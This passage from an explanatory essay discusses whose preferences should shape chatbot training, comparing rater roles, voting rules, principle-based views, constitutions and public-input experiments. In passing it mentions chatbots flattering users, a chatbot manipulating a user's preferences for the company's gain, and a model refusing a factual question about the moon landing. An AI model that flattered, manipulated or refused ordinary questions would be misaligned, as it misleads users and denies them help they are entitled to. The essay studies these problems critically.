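A later judgment isn't necessarily better either. After a month, the chatbot may have changed the person judging, as happened to Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example. The people who warmed to the cold chatbot may just have got used to it.

The case for deferring to momentary choices is weakest when the consequences come later or fall on someone else. For example, when a user asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel doesn't rate the answer. People do act on such advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants reported following an AI's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

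Developers could take a longer view by rewarding return visits, but people can come back because a chatbot helps them or because they have grown attached to it. Kirk and colleagues found attachment growing without any benefit to wellbeing. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future signal, and Chai already judges its selectors by it. A more direct method would be to show users some of their old conversations a month later and ask whether each reply had helped and whether they would want the same again. Comparing the answers with the original reactions would show which kinds of reply people stop endorsing. To check whether the chatbot had shaped those later answers, the developer could randomly assign some users a more neutral version during the month.

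## Arguments about whose preferences should count

How far a chatbot should follow people's wishes depends partly on why the developer asked about them. Better data about those wishes, including what people still want a month later, does not settle the question. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to decide. They can supply evidence about facts or about what a population thinks. Or they can hold authority, which gives the developer a reason to follow their decision even when it disagrees.

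### One contested reply, judged in different roles

Suppose a user asks for a line containing a racial slur from a famous rap song. One reply quotes the line in full, and the other replaces the slur with asterisks. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the full quotation. Coyne's framework would change almost every step of the rating process in this case.

| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do with the 60/40 split |
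| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would | Which reply fits our policy? | Compare answers with the developer's own | Take the majority's choice, or overrule it |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, which reply would do less harm? | See whether raters agree | Take the majority's choice |
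| Give evidence about a population | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Which reply would your community find acceptable? | Check the sample, not agreement between raters | Keep the shares |
| Decide with authority | A random, representative group | Which reply should the chatbot give? | Check that the selection was fair | Apply a voting rule that the developer can justify |

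Majority voting makes most sense for questions of fact. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the developer wants to know how a community feels about a chatbot writing out a slur, and 40 of the raters object, their objections are part of the answer. Recording the split in the reward model may not preserve it in the chatbot's replies, because training with a weak KL penalty (a small β) could still make the chatbot write out the slur almost every time.

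Coyne classifies InstructGPT's use of annotators as "extension" because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Anthropic's early assistant used annotators' judgments as "evidence", since crowdworkers interpreted "helpful" and "harmful" for themselves. Some projects give annotators conflicting roles. A company that recruits a representative panel and then removes members who disagree with its researchers gets neither a faithful copy of its own views nor a legitimate public decision. If it presents the result as the public's choice, it may also appear to share responsibility for decisions it controlled.

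One objection to giving raters authority is that they work for the company. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies with power over the government itself. The comparison holds only if the company really gives up its power to overrule the raters.

Coyne recommends judging different qualities separately. The developer could decide on tone, people with relevant knowledge could judge a medication dose, and a representative sample could show what a community finds offensive. A panel with authority could decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. That question has a factual answer, but Coyne thinks the decision to answer or refuse needs democratic input. Separate reward models would cost more, and someone would still have to weigh their scores against each other. As the flattery example showed, changing one weight can reverse which reply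 scores higher.

### Fair votes and shared principles

RLHF already combines people's preferences, usually through a Borda count that nobody deliberately chose. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argues that developers should choose a voting rule openly. In one proposal, several people rank the replies to each prompt, and an explicit rule combines their rankings before the reward model learns from them. Broad input should make the system fairer, catch mistakes that a narrow group would miss and win wider acceptance. Ideally, that input would reflect everyone the system affects, with representatives for small children and animals.

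The rule for combining ratings affects what scores raters have reason to give. Suppose three people's honest scores for a reply are 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The first person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by giving a 0 instead. The median stays at 6 either way, so that person has no reason to exaggerate, but the median also doesn't reflect how strongly they object.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that even a fair count can include preferences that deserve no weight, such as a wish to see other people suffer or to control their private lives. He would look for principles that people with different values could all accept. He follows the philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. On this view, building one moral theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it, even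 if the theory were true.

Gabriel considers two ways to find shared principles. One is an "overlapping consensus", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, some people value human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because these rights promote welfare. The other is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that people behind the veil would want AI to be safe and probably open to human control, and might want it to benefit the worst-off most.

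People can agree on a principle's wording and still disagree about what it requires. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but interpreted them in substantially different ways. Nearly all the raters in the rap example might accept "do not demean people because of their race" and still split 60/40 over whether quoting a slur violates it.

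Negotiation among everyone affected would be far too slow for everyday replies. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes quicker ways to approximate the agreement that people would reach through fair deliberation. But whoever designs the approximation then has considerable power over what the AI treats as that agreement.

### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for alignment, because people construct them from reasons and values, and a single score may not capture values that people can't easily trade off against each other. The paper proposes that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role, which for a chatbot are the standards of a good assistant.

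A rater may enjoy a flattering reply and still think that a good assistant wouldn't write it. Asking raters "Which do you prefer?" records their enjoyment, while asking "Which would a good assistant write?" can record their judgment. The second question might reduce sycophancy, though researchers would need to test whether raters answer it differently from the first.

The weakness of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal is that people also disagree about what a good assistant does. A doctor's role has long-established rules, but a general-purpose chatbot may act as tutor, clerk and confidant in one afternoon. They accept that such standards are contested and want everyone with a stake to negotiate them, with different standards for different systems. The proposal still needs a fair way to settle disagreements, but these would be about the rules for a role instead of which reply each person likes.

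### Leaving it to users or to developers

Many disputes need no collective answer, because a model can show one user the rap lyric in full and show another the same lyric with asterisks. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone and says that the company therefore invests in custom personalities. The main argument for this approach is that it respects people's freedom to run their own lives. Gabriel mentions John Stuart Mill's harm principle as one possible limit, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

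Letting users customize a chatbot doesn't fully settle whose preferences should count, because a user's request can affect people who have no say in the conversation, such as the other person in a quarrel. Somebody must also set limits on customization and choose the default for users who never change their settings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* compares separate chatbots to a group of friends who settle a disagreement about dinner by going to different restaurants. Separate chatbots could divide people unnecessarily, however, and a government that wants one system for all its citizens can't use them.

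Developers can claim some right to decide because they own the product and its replies affect their reputation. Coyne finds this argument fairly persuasive for matters of style. Letting developers decide also makes responsibility clear, since a company that makes every decision can't blame its raters for the results. The objection is that a few unelected people would then decide how chatbots speak to millions of others.

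Publishing the rules is a partial answer, because it lets outsiders object to a rule but gives them no power to change it. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents it as a public reference point that people can use to criticise the company's approach.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that organisations using RLHF must explain whose preferences they include and how they weigh them. By that standard, a company that publishes a list of rules would also have to disclose weights such as the one on thumbs-up reactions in the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

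### From "people prefer this" to "this is good"

People's choices don't establish what a chatbot ought to do, because people can be mistaken about what is good. This problem is more serious for some questions than for others. If a poem is only meant to please its reader, the reader's enjoyment may be most of what makes it good, but a medication dose is right or wrong regardless of what anyone prefers.

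Preferences can mislead for several reasons, which need different remedies. A user who likes a goldfish poem because it repeats a myth about fish memory may change their mind when corrected. Information may not help with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to their circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people with little opportunity or hope can become reconciled to deprivation. A patient used to poor care might highly rate advice to put up with treatable pain. A manipulated preference, such as Alice's taste for reassurance in Carroll and colleagues' example, may look sound until someone checks how she acquired it.

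One response is to follow idealised preferences, meaning what people would want if they were rational and had all the relevant information. Gabriel thinks this would remove many mistaken preferences but not cruel or self-destructive ones. David Hume argued that a well-informed person who reasons perfectly about how to achieve their aims can still have any aim at all. Some philosophers hold that reason rules out worthless aims, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which aims it supports.

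Another option is to promote people's objective interests, such as health, security, education and relationships. People agree more about these, and a chatbot that served them would be less likely to help users harm themselves. But interests can't be the only standard either, because theft may be in a person's interest and still be wrong. Gabriel concludes that AI needs moral principles that can combine users' instructions with limits. In practice, a developer can train a chatbot only on somebody's beliefs about what is right, so the developer has to choose whose beliefs to use.

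Idealising preferences, by correcting them to what raters would want if they were better informed, also gives power to whoever makes the corrections. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* questions whether a person's "true" values correspond to anything real, and warns that developers could use corrections to remove inconvenient feedback. It would be safer to give raters the missing fact and ask them again, while keeping their original answers. If a rater still likes a poem for its joke about goldfish after learning that the joke relies on a myth, their preference didn't depend on believing the myth.

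### Earlier and later selves

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it is unclear what following a person's preferences means once those preferences change. Lambert and colleagues cite economists who think that people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone might ask an assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. A record of which replies she picks would not capture that preference.

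When Alice later asks for a burger, there is a case for following either her earlier preference or her current one. She planned carefully and foresaw this temptation, but she may have learned something since, and it is her later self who will live with the result. If her doctor has since told her to gain weight, holding her to the old plan would be foolish. People could not act on what they learn if their earlier preferences always took priority, or commit themselves to a plan if their later ones always did.

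Keswani and colleagues' distinction between reflection and fatigue suggests that why Alice's preference changed matters more than when. A change that the chatbot caused is especially suspect if the company gains from it. Manipulation could also lead Alice to endorse the change later, so she could say in advance which kinds of influence she would accept, though she can't foresee everything. When the reason for a change is unclear, the chatbot could remind her of her earlier instruction and ask whether it still stands, which takes little effort and leaves the decision with her.

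For Gabriel, a real consensus on shared principles must be stable, so that people still support the principles after seeing them in practice. A vote held before a chatbot's release can't show whether they will.

### What a written constitution changes

Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, moves much of the human judgment from individual replies to a written list of principles.

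1. A language model answers a prompt and then revises its answer several times, each time following a principle from the list. The final versions become training examples.
2. A feedback model reads a prompt, some of the principles and two replies, A and B. The probability that it picks A becomes a label for training the reward model.
3. The reward model then trains the chatbot, as in ordinary RLHF.

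*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles more easily than thousands of opaque choices by crowdworkers. But a chatbot won't necessarily follow a rule just because people can understand it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how well models trained this way follow individual principles.

Coyne traces the judgments in this method to the people who write the constitution, who extend their own views through it, and to the feedback model, which draws on its training text to decide what a word like "respectful" means. If the model gives the full rap quotation a probability of 0.6, that number looks like the raters' 60% but reflects only one model's leaning. It doesn't show whether people disagree or which people do.

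### Two attempts to ask the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public supply the principles. Their 1,002 participants matched the US adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but the team excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, 275 statements remained.

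An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The team estimated the share of each group that agreed with a statement, multiplied the two shares to get a score, and kept statements that scored above about 0.72. A kept statement therefore needed at least 72% agreement in both groups. A statement supported by 95% of one group and 40% of another group half its size would have 77% support overall but score only 0.38, so the team would reject it.

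*Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the concern that this process still amounts to majority rule. The scoring protects a minority large enough to form its own group, but a statement opposed by 5% of participants could still score 0.90 if those participants were spread evenly across both groups.

The researchers also made many choices themselves. They wrote 21 opening statements, merged similar ideas and reworded statements as instructions. They chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described good behaviour than bad.

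The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in mathematics and language understanding, and human raters found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which means that one model would win about 53% of comparisons. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

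The public's model matched every political group's poll answers slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to its more frequent refusals to give political opinions. Its constitution called for impartiality, so a lower match with people's political opinions may mean that the model was following their wishes about how it should behave.

Public input replaced only some of the human judgments in training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same existing human feedback. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, a task they say needs much more human care.

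OpenAI's 2025 survey left more of the decision to the company. About 1,000 people in 19 countries were each given 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same replies according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

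Participants ranked example replies and never voted on the rules, so the 80% figure doesn't show that 80% of people supported the Model Spec. The ranking model had also been trained on human preferences, which may have made its rankings under the Spec more like the participants'. Researchers and another model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI decided which to adopt without asking participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

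According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected participants' wish for more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion, and deferred their wish to allow erotica for consenting adults. Overruling participants on political targeting was arguably reasonable, since they judged single replies and had no reason to consider the possible effects of millions of them. But in Coyne's terms, OpenAI used the public as a source of evidence and kept the authority to decide.

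*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, published the criteria that participants wrote and rated for each prompt. One criterion for a prompt on whether a universal basic income would help the US economy was that the reply should give arguments on both sides, and another was that it should take a clear, one-sided stance. A condensed version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, includes the first criterion but not the second. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The full and condensed sets each predicted a little over 60% of people's choices between new replies, so a test of average accuracy can miss the loss of minority views.

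Asking participants what they think of the process tests its legitimacy more directly. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which 500 Americans proposed and compared values for answering three divisive prompts, including one about abortion. Afterwards, 89% considered the result fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. However, they had all taken part, and most people affected by a chatbot will not have taken part in such a process. A developer could show the same result to people who had no say in it and ask whether they would accept a chatbot that followed it.
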